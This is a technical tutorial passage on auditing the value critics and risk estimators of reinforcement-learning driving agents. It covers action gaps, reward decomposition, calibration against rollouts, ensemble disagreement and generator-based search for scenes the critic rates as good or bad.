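For the careful agent, the large gap lasts exactly one step, because braking no longer helps after that. In practice, uncertainty about the road surface or the pedestrian's movements would spread the gap over more steps, but an auditor who samples the curve every half-second could still miss it.

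The unaware agent's gap stays small even in the true values, because if it brakes for one step, it then resumes driving and hits the pedestrian slightly later. A small gap therefore means that this one choice matters little given how the agent will drive afterwards, not that the scene is safe. With an accurate critic, the state value of about −14 would reveal the danger.

### Critical states

Huang and colleagues use a measure similar to the action gap to choose scenes for people to review. They call a state critical if the value of the best action exceeds the average value of all actions by more than a chosen threshold. If an agent has not learned to stop at red lights, its list of critical states should contain no red lights, and a reviewer might notice that they are missing.

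The team tested the idea with two agents that steered a car through slower traffic in a simple highway simulator. One had trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. The agents' crash rates were close, at one crash per 700 steps and one per 640, but the less trained agent failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. For each agent, they took the most critical tenth of 10,000 recorded steps, sorted these into ten groups of similar scenes, and kept the most critical scene from each group.

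Sixty participants saw either critical states, randomly chosen scenes or a one-minute drive. The researchers then showed them new situations and asked whether they would take control from the agent. Only those who had seen critical states chose to take control significantly more often from the weaker agent than from the better one. Their trust ratings also favoured the better agent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

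The study suggests that action values can reveal a weakness that crash rates don't show. But finding a missing hazard this way is hard because the viewer has to notice what is absent from ten pictures, and the hazard may not have come up in the recorded drives. An auditor can avoid this problem by building a scene with a red light and computing the gap.

The choice of formula matters when there are many actions. Suppose that 199 of 200 steering angles are worth 15 and one, which would hit a cyclist, is worth −14. The highest value minus the lowest is 29, but the highest minus the average is only about 0.15. Subtracting the average is suitable for finding scenes in which most actions fail. To check whether the critic gives a low value to one particular dangerous action, the auditor needs the lowest value or, better, the value of that action.

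### Splitting the value by reward component

A large gap still doesn't show which part of the reward causes it. If the reward is a weighted sum of components, such as progress and collisions, then the action value is the same weighted sum of component values:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_i w_i\,Q_i(s,a)$$

Here Qᵢ is the expected return from component i alone and wᵢ is its weight. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) shows these component values for a strategy game as "reward bars", with one bar per component for each action.

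At the last chance to brake in the crossing example, continuing has a progress bar of 2.9 and a collision bar of −17.1, so the critic predicts a collision if the car continues. Braking has a progress bar of 15.5 and no collision bar. The critic's estimate for continuing is 34.3 points lower than it would be on a clear road. The collision bar accounts for only half of that difference, and the rest is lost progress.

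The bars are less useful for the state value. The collision bar is zero both for the careful agent, because it will stop, and for the unaware critic, because it predicts no collision. To tell them apart, the auditor has to look at the bars for the dangerous action.

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) adds a measure called influence, which is how far the agent's preferred action moves when a component of the value estimate is removed. A component can be large and have almost no influence if the agent would receive it whatever it did. The paper demonstrates the measure on simulated tasks such as landing a spacecraft, not on driving.

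Influence can mislead an auditor who is looking for hazards. In the crossing example, removing the collision component leaves braking at 15.5 and going on at 2.9, so braking still has the higher value. The collision penalty has no influence on the choice, but the agent still responds to the pedestrian because losing the rest of the drive is enough to make it brake.

A critic trained to output a single number cannot be split into components later, so the network needs a separate output for each component during training. MacGlashan and colleagues found that a simple version of this approach produced worse agents than ordinary SAC until they made two changes to the training method.

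#### Reward components in driving

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents in a simple highway simulator with separate values for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane. They showed people these values as bars and asked them to work out each agent's priorities. The bars helped more than a selection of important scenes did.

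The design has a gap for safety audits because crashes have no bar of their own, even though a crash subtracts 3 points and ends the drive. Danger would mainly shorten the bars for the rewards that a crash cuts off, and a viewer could mistake that for a change in the agent's preferences.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, gave collisions their own value estimate. They started with imitation-trained planners that had no critic. They altered the planners' trajectories in a photorealistic simulator, recorded what happened, and trained four separate action-value models on the results, for progress along the route, distance from the route, collisions and speeding. While driving, the system generates several candidate trajectories and follows the one with the highest weighted sum of the four estimates.

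The team removed one estimate at a time to see what each contributed. The table gives driving scores out of 100 for a version built on the UniAD planner, in 70 ordinary scenes that were not in the training data.

| Estimate removed | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.9 |
| Collisions | 60.8 |
| Speeding | 56.6 |
| Distance from route | 43.2 |
| Progress along route | 5.1 |

Removing the collision estimate made almost no difference in ordinary traffic. But in ten scenes with a road user that behaved dangerously, the full system scored 70.4 and the version without the estimate scored 39.2. Part of that difference comes from another module that only the full system had. Even so, an auditor who tested only ordinary traffic could easily conclude that the collision estimate was useless.

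The collision estimate has two limits. Its reward also penalises leaving the drivable area, so a low value near a pedestrian on the kerb could mean that the car is about to hit the pedestrian or mount the kerb. The estimates cover only five steps, or 1.25 seconds. A car at 10 metres per second travels 12.5 metres in that time, so a pedestrian 50 metres ahead would be far beyond that distance.

The added models also process the camera images themselves, so a response to a pedestrian may come from them rather than from the planner.

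#### Splitting the value by time

A value can also be split by when the agent expects each reward. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) trains the network to predict the expected reward at each future step instead of one total. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) combines this split with reward components and can predict events instead of rewards.

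Neither of the two papers studies driving, but their methods are general. In a driving audit, they would help most with the fourth explanation, the distant collision. Hitting the pedestrian 100 steps ahead lowers the discounted total by only 0.2 points, but an undiscounted forecast for each step would show a loss of 20 points at step 100.

### Separate risk estimates

A risk estimate predicts only whether a named event will happen within a set time, and leaves out progress, comfort and everything else in the reward. It usually has no discounting, so a collision two seconds away counts as much as one half a second away. It still depends on how the agent drives. A careful agent has a low collision risk near a pedestrian because it will stop, so the auditor needs an estimate for a specific dangerous action.

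*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) built such an estimate into a driving agent. The policy proposes the car's next half-second of movement, and a collision critic predicts whether this will lead to a collision within a short period, such as 2.5 seconds. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the policy proposes another movement, taking the rejected ones into account. In simulations based on Waymo's recorded traffic, this reduced the share of drives with a collision from 2.20% to 1.68%.

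The agent has no ordinary value critic, since the team trained the policy directly on the outcomes of whole simulated drives. The collision critic is the only estimate available for an audit, and its usefulness depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Warnings that were correct | Collisions it warned of | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 21% | 93% | 3.7 s |
| 0.75 | 68% | 74% | 2.1 s |
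| 0.80 | 87% | 31% | 1.0 s |

An auditor should not read the output as a probability, even though it looks like one. At a threshold of 0.70, every warning has a score of at least 0.70, but only 21% of the warnings are correct. The steepness of the change also makes scenes hard to compare, because an edit that moves the score from 0.72 to 0.78 may matter far more than one that moves it by the same amount elsewhere on the scale.

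The critic may also lack map input. Its two main processing blocks handle the movements of the ego vehicle and other road users, and Guo and colleagues describe no layer for the map. Without map input, the critic could not respond directly to a crossing or a stop line.

#### Planners without a critic

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a risk estimate to a trained planner without retraining it. RiskMonitor, a small network, predicts whether the planned path will bring the car within a metre of another road user over the next three seconds. One version uses only the internal signals from which the planner calculates its own path and the paths of others. A second version also uses the predicted paths.

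Both versions were tested on four planners with real recorded traffic. Given one plan that leads to a collision and one that does not, the first version assigned the higher risk to the colliding plan in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the planner. The second version did so in 90% to 91% of cases.

The first version is more interesting for an audit because it has no camera input of its own. If it can predict a collision, the planner must contain information about the danger. The planner still chose the dangerous path, so it did not use that information well enough. That is a different fault from failing to register the road user, and a value estimate alone could not separate the two.

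A low risk estimate is harder to interpret than a high one, because the planner may have missed the hazard or the monitor may have failed to find the relevant signal. Between 11% and 21% of the collisions involved an object that the planner had not detected. The first version of the monitor still ranked most of these as riskier than normal driving, but at a fixed rate of false alarms it caught a smaller share of them than of the other collisions.

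Xiong and colleagues also let the monitor trigger the brakes in simulated emergencies. UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7% with the second version and to 26.5% with the first. All of these scenarios were dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would brake unnecessarily. In the recorded traffic, even the better version missed about half of the dangerous episodes at one false alarm every two minutes. Catching 71% to 84% of them meant a false alarm every 30 seconds. That rate would be intolerable in a car but is acceptable in an audit, where each alarm only marks a scene for closer inspection.

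### Telling the four explanations apart

Together, the readings can narrow down why a state value near a pedestrian looks ordinary. The table shows the readings to expect if the critic and the risk predictor are otherwise accurate.

| Explanation | State value now | Action gap at the last chance to brake | Predicted risk of going on at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not register the pedestrian | As on a clear road | Small | Low, if the predictor uses the agent's own signals |
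| The agent expects to avoid the collision | Slightly lower | Large | High |
| The reward ignores the collision | As on a clear road | Small | High |
| The collision is too far ahead | As on a clear road | Large | High |

The most useful single reading is the action gap, the difference in value between braking and going on, at the last chance to brake. A car at 10 metres per second that brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 8.3 metres to stop, so the auditor can place the pedestrian slightly farther away than that and measure the gap there. If the gap is large, the critic has learned that hitting the pedestrian is bad, and the ordinary value at 50 metres has a harmless explanation.

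If the gap is small, the auditor should check the reward next, since reading the code takes less work than training a risk predictor. A reward that penalizes the collision, or ends the drive when it happens, rules out the third explanation. The agent may then not be registering the pedestrian, or the critic's estimates may be wrong for this scene, a possibility the table omits.

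## Checking that the critic is accurate and speaks for the policy

The most direct way to check a critic is to let the agent drive on from a scene many times in simulation and measure how much reward it collects. With enough of these runs, called rollouts, the average return comes close to the true state value, and the auditor can compare it with the critic's estimate.

### Calibration against rollouts

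1. Freeze the agent. Use a policy and a critic saved at the same moment in training, and stop all learning, because the true values change whenever the policy does.
2. Sample scenes from the agent's own drives in categories that matter to the audit, such as a red light ahead, a pedestrian near the lane and a clear road. Add matched pairs, such as the same crossing with and without a pedestrian.
3. Restore each scene in the simulator and let the agent drive on from it K times, with different random behaviour from other road users each time.
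4. Calculate the discounted return of each rollout, using the reward and discount factor from training.
5. Average the returns for each scene and compare the result with the critic's estimate.

If G₁ to G_K are the returns of the rollouts from scene s, the reference value is

$$\bar G(s)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}G_k$$

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, use this average to test the critics of language models.

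Small mistakes in steps 3 and 4 can make an accurate critic look wrong. During training, the policy usually picks its actions partly at random, while a deployed agent often takes the most probable action. The first rollouts should use the random version, because the critic learned to predict that version's returns. For an agent trained with SAC, the returns must include the bonus for varied actions. Many training programs also rescale rewards, so the auditor has to apply the same scaling.

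Rollouts must also be long enough that the rewards they leave out carry little weight. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward's weight takes about 46 seconds to fall to 1% of its full value. With γ = 0.999, it takes nearly eight minutes. An auditor can stop earlier and add the critic's estimate for the final scene, but this partly compares the critic with itself.

Three measures summarize the result over n scenes. Bias is the average error, which shows whether the critic's estimates are too high or too low overall. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the typical size of an error in either direction. Rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 if the critic puts the scenes in the right order and −1 if it exactly reverses them.

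$$\text{bias}=\frac1n\sum_i\big(V_i-\bar G_i\big)\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i\big(V_i-\bar G_i\big)^2}\qquad \rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here Vᵢ is the critic's estimate for scene i, and dᵢ is the difference between the scene's positions in the two rankings. The formula for ρ assumes no ties. The table compares three invented critics on four scenes, far fewer scenes than a real audit would need.

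| Scene | Rollout average | Critic A | Critic B | Critic C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 20 | 23 | 15.3 | 20 |
| Pedestrian waiting at the kerb | 17 | 20 | 14.9 | 15 |
| Red light ahead | 15 | 18 | 15.1 | 17 |
| Pedestrian stepping out | 8 | 11 | 14.7 | 8 |
| **Bias** | | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **RMSE** | | 3.0 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| **Rank correlation** | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Finding the scenes with the lowest values requires only a correct ranking, as does checking that a red light lowers the value. Critic A works well for both. Its constant bias also cancels when the auditor subtracts one scene's value from another's. The auditor needs accurate values to judge how much a hazard matters, compare an action gap with a fixed threshold, or compare two agents. Critic B would fail at these tasks despite its zero bias, because its estimate drops by 0.6 points instead of 12 when a pedestrian steps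 out.

### How many rollouts are enough

The reference value is itself uncertain. If returns from a scene have a standard deviation of σ, their average over K rollouts has a standard error of σ/√K. With σ = 10, the standard error is 1 point for 100 rollouts and 0.5 points for 400.

Comparing two scenes is harder because both averages are uncertain. With 100 rollouts each, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 points. In the previous section's example, a pedestrian ten steps ahead lowered a careful agent's value by 2.7 points, which would barely be distinguishable from noise. Using the same random seeds for both scenes usually helps because much of the random variation in traffic then cancels out.

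Rollouts can also miss rare collisions. If one rollout in a hundred ends in a crash, there is a 37% chance that 100 rollouts contain no crash. The reference value would then be too high, and a critic whose estimate correctly included the crash risk would look too pessimistic.

Running 100 rollouts of 46 seconds each for 300 scenes requires 383 hours of driving, which would take 16 days in a simulator that runs in real time. Simple simulators are much faster. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports training at about 46,000 steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, the calibration would take about five minutes, or up to three hours if the policy also has to drive 31 other vehicles.

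Researchers sometimes run many more rollouts. *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025), a study of simulated robots, used 2,048 for each of 256 state-action pairs, or more than half a million in total.

### What tests of critics have found

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) tested critics on tasks such as making a simulated two-legged robot walk. On new data, the critics matched their training targets closely, but their estimates differed from the actual returns by about 50%. Both can be true because the targets include the critic's own earlier estimates. For an auditor, a low error against those targets is therefore weak evidence that the critic is accurate. *Improving Deep Policy Gradients with Value Function Search* (Marchesini and Amato, 2023) still described critics as struggling to fit actual returns.

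In a more recent test, Li and colleagues trained a language model on mathematics problems with PPO, and its critic estimated the chance of a correct answer at each point in a solution. They checked these estimates by letting the model finish the solution many times from the same point. The true chance often rose or fell sharply from one step to the next, while the critic's estimate stayed nearly flat. They saw the same effect in FrozenLake, a simple maze game, and it became stronger as the maze grew.

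They identify two causes. Their language model receives one reward R at the end, with no discounting, so every point in a solution has the same training target. The critic's average squared error over T points then splits into two parts:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t}(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_{t}(v_t-\bar v)^2$$

Here v_t is the estimate at point t and v̄ is the average estimate. The last term penalizes any variation within a solution, even when the true values vary. The other cause is that neighbouring points are almost identical, so training on all of them repeatedly pushes their estimates in the same direction. When the team trained the critic on only three well-separated points per solution, its squared error fell by 11% to 36%, depending on the position in the solution.

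Driving agents usually receive rewards at every step, so the formula does not apply to them directly. But the second cause could still affect a driving critic, because driving scenes a tenth of a second apart are also almost identical. Li and colleagues found that PPO critics could tell promising solutions from poor ones but missed the changes within each solution. The same fault would be easy to miss in a driving critic, which would get a high rank correlation by correctly ranking a quiet road above a busy junction, yet barely respond when a pedestrian steps out at that junction. The matched pairs in step 2 are meant to detect this fault.

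*Hista and Numca* (2026), another study of language models, describes a PPO critic whose estimates are even flatter, collapsing to the average reward for the problem. Neither study measures the error in a driving critic, so an auditor can't assume it is small.

### Why action values come out too high

Critics that estimate action values have an additional problem. DQN's training target for an action is the next reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next scene, according to the critic's own estimates:

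$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high. Suppose that braking and going on are both worth 10, and that each estimate is equally likely to be 1 point too high or 1 point too low. The higher of the two is 11 in three cases out of four, so it averages 10.5. That extra half point then spreads back to earlier scenes through their training targets. If this happened at every step with γ = 0.95, the estimates would end up 9.5 points too high.

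*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Double DQN, a common remedy for DQN's overestimation that separates choosing the best action from estimating its value. SAC has a similar weakness because it trains its policy to find actions that the critic rates highly. PPO's critic averages over the policy's actions instead of taking a maximum, so it doesn't have this upward bias, although its estimates can still be too high or too low.

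Training corrects some of the inflation. An agent tends to try an overrated action, gets less reward than the critic predicted, and the estimate falls. This correction never happens for scenes and actions that are off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in training, so the inflation is worst there. For example, a critic may give a high value to swerving onto the pavement because the agent never tried it.

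Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, prove a related result for a driving planner. SAFER uses a world model, a network that predicts what follows from a scene and an action, to score candidate manoeuvres, and it picks the highest score. Let J be the predicted score, J* the true one, â the planner's choice and a* the best candidate. If the prediction errors average zero for every candidate, then

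$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\hat a)-J^*(\hat a)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[J^*(a^*)-J^*(\hat a)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

On average, then, the planner overestimates the value of the manoeuvre it picks by at least as much as it loses by not picking the best one. An auditor who searches for the scene with the lowest estimated value faces the opposite bias, because the search favours scenes that the critic underrates.

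World models can also make a critic's value estimates too optimistic. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a robot whose world model predicted, in an unfamiliar situation, that the robot would jump from the brink of failure to a safe position. A critic trained on such predictions learns to rate the situation as safe.

### Disagreement among critics as a warning

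An auditor can use rollouts to measure a critic's error, but running them for every scene would take too much computation. The auditor can instead train several critics on the same task and treat disagreement between their estimates as a warning sign. Plentiful training data pushes the critics towards the same estimate, but their estimates can differ where data was sparse.

Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, tested this with a simulated truck that had to cross a junction. They trained ten networks to estimate action values. They added a fixed network with random weights to each one, so that the estimates differ until training data makes them converge. The cars on the crossing road drove at up to 15 metres per second in training and up to 25 in the test.

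Collisions increased significantly with the faster traffic. The team added a rule that made the truck stop before the junction, if it still could, whenever the ten estimates for the chosen action differed too much. With a strict enough limit, collisions fell to almost zero, but the truck more often ran out of time before crossing. The method needs enough networks and added randomness, or the estimates stay close together even in unfamiliar traffic. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) also includes measures to keep its driving critics from becoming identical.

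Marvi and colleagues get a similar signal from a single network by running it five times on each scene with different parts randomly switched off. They calculate an uncertainty score by adding the spread of the value estimates to a measure of how much the policy's choices vary. Across 113,000 simulated drives, 1.01% of the tenth with the lowest scores failed, compared with 14.96% of the tenth with the highest. Failures included collisions, leaving the road and not finishing. The score doesn't show how much the critic's part contributes, but it would help an auditor decide which scenes to check with rollouts first.

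An auditor who receives an agent with only one critic can train several new critics on the frozen agent's rollouts. Their disagreement shows which scenes the rollouts covered poorly, but not where the original critic is wrong.

Agreement among critics is much weaker evidence than disagreement, because critics trained on the same data can share the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) demonstrated this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car and a learned safety value, which estimates how close the car will come to failure even if it takes the safest available actions. They trained the world model on ordinary driving and then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictions there were wrong but still disagreed little, and the car collided with an obstacle.

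A method that compared the safety value with its own training target also failed to prevent a collision. The value and the target relied on the same faulty world model, so they could agree and still be wrong. Comparing each prediction with what the car observed next did reveal the problem. When Cao and Bansal made the safety estimate more cautious as the prediction error grew, the car steered away in time.

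Missing information can also keep disagreement low. *When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (2026), a study of driving with a limited view, warns that an ensemble predicting only what the car can observe may show no disagreement about a vehicle hidden from view. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a similar limit for safety estimates computed from a compressed version of the scene. If the compression discards the difference between a safe scene and a dangerous one, both get the same estimate. Disagreement among ten critics that shared this compressed version could not reveal the difference either.

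### When braking looks dangerous

A critic or risk predictor can also be accurate on recorded drives for the wrong reason. Drivers brake hard when something is about to go wrong, so hard braking and collisions often occur close together in driving data. Qu and colleagues point out that a network trained to predict collisions from such data can learn that braking itself is a sign of danger. A planner using that network would avoid braking when it most needs to brake.

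This would be a mistake. In their data, among scenes where an expert driver would have braked for a hazard, the car collided within the next 1.6 seconds about half as often when it braked as when it didn't.

SAFER corrects the problem during training. For each recorded sequence of actions, the training program makes a copy with more braking and uses the world model to predict what would follow from each version. It then penalizes the risk predictor whenever the copy with more braking gets the higher risk:

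$$\text{penalty}=\text{average of }\max\big(0,\;p_{\text{more braking}}-p_{\text{recorded}}\big)$$

The penalty can change only the risk predictor. If it could change the world model too, training could reduce the penalty by making the recorded driving look more dangerous.

The correction assumes that braking never makes a collision more likely, but it sometimes does. In one of the team's two simulators, other vehicles replay recorded movements and don't react to the agent, so a car that slows down can be hit from behind. The team left the penalty out when it continued training in that simulator. The correction also makes one audit test less informative. A drop in predicted risk when the car brakes may only show that the penalty worked, so the auditor still has to test whether the predicted risk rises when a pedestrian appears.

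#### Recorded collisions and the agent's own

SAFER also shows why an auditor should calibrate on the agent's own driving. It first tested the risk predictor on 450 recorded collisions from the training data. From one second before impact, the predictor gave 95% to 97% of them a collision probability above 0.5, and it raised no false alarms in 4,500 decisions from safe driving.

The team then let the finished system drive, and it had 68 collisions while moving. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, the predicted probability rose above 0.5 in only 4% of the collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. This is probably because the planner had already rejected the manoeuvres that looked risky, so most of the remaining collisions were ones the risk predictor had missed.

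The predictor's risk rankings were much more reliable than its probabilities. Two seconds before impact, a randomly chosen collision still had an 89% chance of getting a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen safe moment. An auditor could therefore use the predictor to choose scenes for closer inspection, but not to judge how likely a crash is.

### Whether the critic describes this policy

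An accurate critic may still predict outcomes for a different policy from the one that is driving. SAFER, for example, trains its value outputs to match the values that an expert agent assigns to scenes. A low value means that the expert would do badly from there, but SAFER's own planner might do better or worse. *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) addresses a related mismatch, in which a policy that starts as an imperfect imitation of an expert may earn different returns from the expert. Its method trains the critic on new rollouts of the imitating policy. The same problem arises if developers later retrain the policy, or add a safety rule that overrides it, as in the truck example, without updating the critic.

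Even a critic trained alongside the policy can use information that the policy does not. In some agents, such as the network that Wu and colleagues trained, the two share most of their layers. If the shared layers detect a pedestrian, that information is available to the policy, but its final layers may make little use of it. In other agents, the policy and the critic are separate networks. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) analyses this arrangement and shows how errors in the critic can bias the policy's training. A separate critic may have learned to recognize a hazard that the policy does not respond to, or the reverse.

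An auditor can test for this by checking whether the probability of braking rises in the scenes where the value falls. For a policy with a fixed list of actions, the probability of braking is the sum over all the actions that slow the car:

$$P_{\text{brake}}(s)=\sum_{a\,\text{slows the car}}\pi(a\mid s)$$

The agents that Marvi and colleagues trained choose among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering, so the probability of braking would be the sum of the probabilities of all combinations that brake, whatever the steering angle. The auditor calculates V and the probability of braking for both scenes in each matched pair, then compares the change in V with the change in that probability.

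| When the pedestrian appears | Probability of braking rises | Probability of braking stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Value falls** | Critic and policy both respond | The critic predicts a loss that the policy does nothing to avoid |
| **Value stays the same** | The policy responds, and the critic may expect braking to cost little or may be too flat | Neither responds, or the pedestrian is too far away to matter |

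The most worrying result is that the critic's value estimate falls but the policy's braking does not change. An accurate critic lowers its estimate most when the policy is not going to brake, so the critic may have learned from collisions that the policy keeps having. Before concluding this, the auditor should check whether the policy steers around the pedestrian instead, and whether there is still time to stop.

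The auditor should repeat the test at several distances from the crossing, down to the last point where braking can prevent a collision. A car travelling at 10 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if it brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, so an agent 50 metres away has no reason to brake yet, even if its critic has already lowered the value. The test adds little for a DQN agent, whose critic is also its policy.

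#### Critics with privileged information

Some developers give the critic information from the simulator that the policy never receives, such as the exact positions of hidden road users. They can do this because the finished agent can drive without its critic. The extra information can make the critic much better. In *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a study of language models, a critic with privileged information put about 94% of pairs of late-stage states in the right order, compared with 78% for a standard PPO critic.

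In a driving audit, however, such a critic can make the agent look better than it is. Suppose a parked van completely hides a pedestrian. The privileged critic lowers its estimate, but the policy receives the same input as it would without the pedestrian, so its probability of braking cannot change. The auditor should therefore list the critic's inputs separately from the policy's. If they differ, the auditor can train a new critic on the frozen agent's rollouts using only the policy's inputs, and calibrate it the same way.

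## Generating scenes that the agent rates as good or bad

Value-guided search uses a critic's value estimates to find scenes, so it can reveal gaps in the critic's learning that a checklist would miss. The auditor adjusts a generated scene until the estimate is very low, very high or very different between two actions, and then looks at what the scene contains. If the lowest-rated scenes are full of red lights and oncoming lorries, the critic has probably learned that these things reduce reward.

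Rupprecht and colleagues posted the method as a preprint in 2019 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. They applied it to agents that play Atari video games and to two agents in a driving simulator they built. Their main driving result is based on the absence of a hazard from the generated scenes, which is much harder to interpret than the presence of an object.

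### Why the search needs a generator

The critic is a neural network, so an auditor can calculate how a small change to any pixel would change its estimate. The simplest search would start from random noise and repeatedly shift every pixel in the direction that lowers the estimate. When Rupprecht and colleagues optimized pixels this way for a game-playing agent, the resulting images produced strong responses in the network but looked nothing like the game. Blurring the image during the search did not help, nor did random shifts, rotations and crops, although such techniques work for image classifiers.

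They therefore restricted the search to images that a generator can produce. Their generator is a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks trained together. The encoder compresses a frame into 100 numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the frame from the code. A frame for one of the driving agents has 128 × 128 pixels, too many for the code to store individually, so the networks have to learn what the frames have in common, such as the shape of the road and the usual outline of a car.

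The word "variational" refers to randomness in the code. For each of the 100 numbers, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a random draw around that mean:

$$c_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i z_i,\qquad z_i\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The decoder has to rebuild the same frame from slightly different codes, so it learns to turn similar codes into similar scenes, which makes the codes searchable. Ideally, a small change to the code moves a car or switches a light, whereas a small change to the pixels would only add noise.

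The team recorded 10,000 frames of training data while the agent acted, with 10% of its actions replaced by random ones. Training the generator took about four hours on one graphics card. The agent stays frozen throughout, so the method works on a finished agent, whatever algorithm trained it.

### What the generator is trained to preserve

For a frame s and its reconstruction ŝ, training minimizes a sum of three terms:

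$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_p+\eta\,\mathcal L_a+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{KL},\qquad \eta=10^{-3},\;\lambda=10^{-4}$$

The pixel term L_p measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. Written out per pixel, it is

$$\mathcal L_p=\sum_i w_i(\hat s_i-s_i)^2,\qquad w_i=\frac{|\partial\pi/\partial s_i|}{\sum_j|\partial\pi/\partial s_j|}$$

Each pixel's weight wᵢ is its saliency, meaning how strongly a change to that pixel would affect the agent's choice of action. If all pixels had equal weight, the generator could leave out small objects with almost no increase in its error. The ball in the game Pong, for example, might cover four pixels of an 84 × 84 image, or 0.06% of the picture. In the submarine game Seaquest, most of the weight fell on the player's submarine and nearby enemies. Saliency maps are poor evidence of why a network acts as it does, but here the team uses them only to decide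 which parts of the image to draw carefully.

The agent term L_a penalizes a reconstruction that looks right but changes the agent's output A, such as the action values of a DQN:

$$\mathcal L_a=\lVert A(s)-A(\hat s)\rVert^2$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's means and spreads are from a standard normal distribution:

$$\mathcal L_{KL}=\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\big)$$

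It is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1. If the codes stay close to this distribution, a random draw from it should decode to a plausible scene, so the search can start from such a draw.

### How the search runs

The search adjusts x, the list of means and spreads that describes a code, to minimize an energy E:

$$E(x)=T\big(A(g(x))\big)+\alpha\,R(x)$$

Here g is the decoder and T is the target, a score that the auditor calculates from the agent's output. R is the same divergence as in training, and α is its weight.

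1. Start from a random code.
2. Decode it into a scene and run the agent's network on the scene.
3. Calculate E, and work out how a small change to each number in the code would change it.
4. Move the code slightly in the direction that lowers E, leaving both networks unchanged.
5. Repeat until E stops falling, then look at the scene.

The decoder may draw nonsense from codes unlike those in training, so R keeps the search from drifting to them. With a spread of 1, moving one mean from 0 to 4 adds 8 to R. A rare scene may need such an unusual code, so R also makes it harder to find rare scenes, which auditors are often looking for.

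### Low values, high values and large gaps

The target for low-value scenes, T⁻, is a smoothed version of the highest action value. For action values q₁ to q_m,

$$T^-(q)=\frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}}$$

The larger β is, the closer T⁻ comes to the highest action value. Minimizing T⁻ finds scenes in which even the best action has a low value. The opposite target, T⁺(q) = −T⁻(−q), is a smoothed version of the lowest action value, and maximizing it finds scenes in which even the worst action has a high value. The difference, T^±(q) = T⁻(q) − T⁺(q), is a smoothed gap between the highest and lowest action values, and maximizing it finds scenes in which one action is good and another is bad.

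The table applies the three targets to an invented car with two actions, using β = 1.

| Scene | Brake | Go on | T⁻ (minimize) | T⁺ (maximize) | T^± (maximize) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 19.0 | 20.0 | 19.7 | **19.3** | 0.5 |
| Last chance to brake | 15.5 | −14.3 | 15.5 | −14.3 | **29.8** |
| Too late to stop | −17.0 | −16.0 | **−16.3** | −16.7 | 0.5 |

Each target selects a different scene, shown in bold. T⁻ selects the accident that the car can no longer avoid, while T^± selects the moment when braking would still prevent it.

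Gradient descent lowers E, which suits T⁻, but T⁺ and T^± need a minus sign that the preprint omits. The surrounding text makes clear that Rupprecht and colleagues intended to maximize both. In this example, descending on T⁺ as printed would end at the scene where it is too late to stop, the opposite of what the auditor wants. Their supplement adds S⁺, the sum of all the action values, and its negative, S⁻, which also have to be maximized.

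The scale of the rewards also matters. If a developer had divided all rewards by 100 for training and the auditor still used β = 1, the smoothing would be much stronger. T⁻ for the last chance to brake would then be 2.8 in the original units instead of 15.5, and the search would score a good escape route as mediocre.

### Checks on the generated images

The team tested what information the generator loses by having agents play while seeing only reconstructed frames. The scores below are averages over 20 runs.

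| Frames the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
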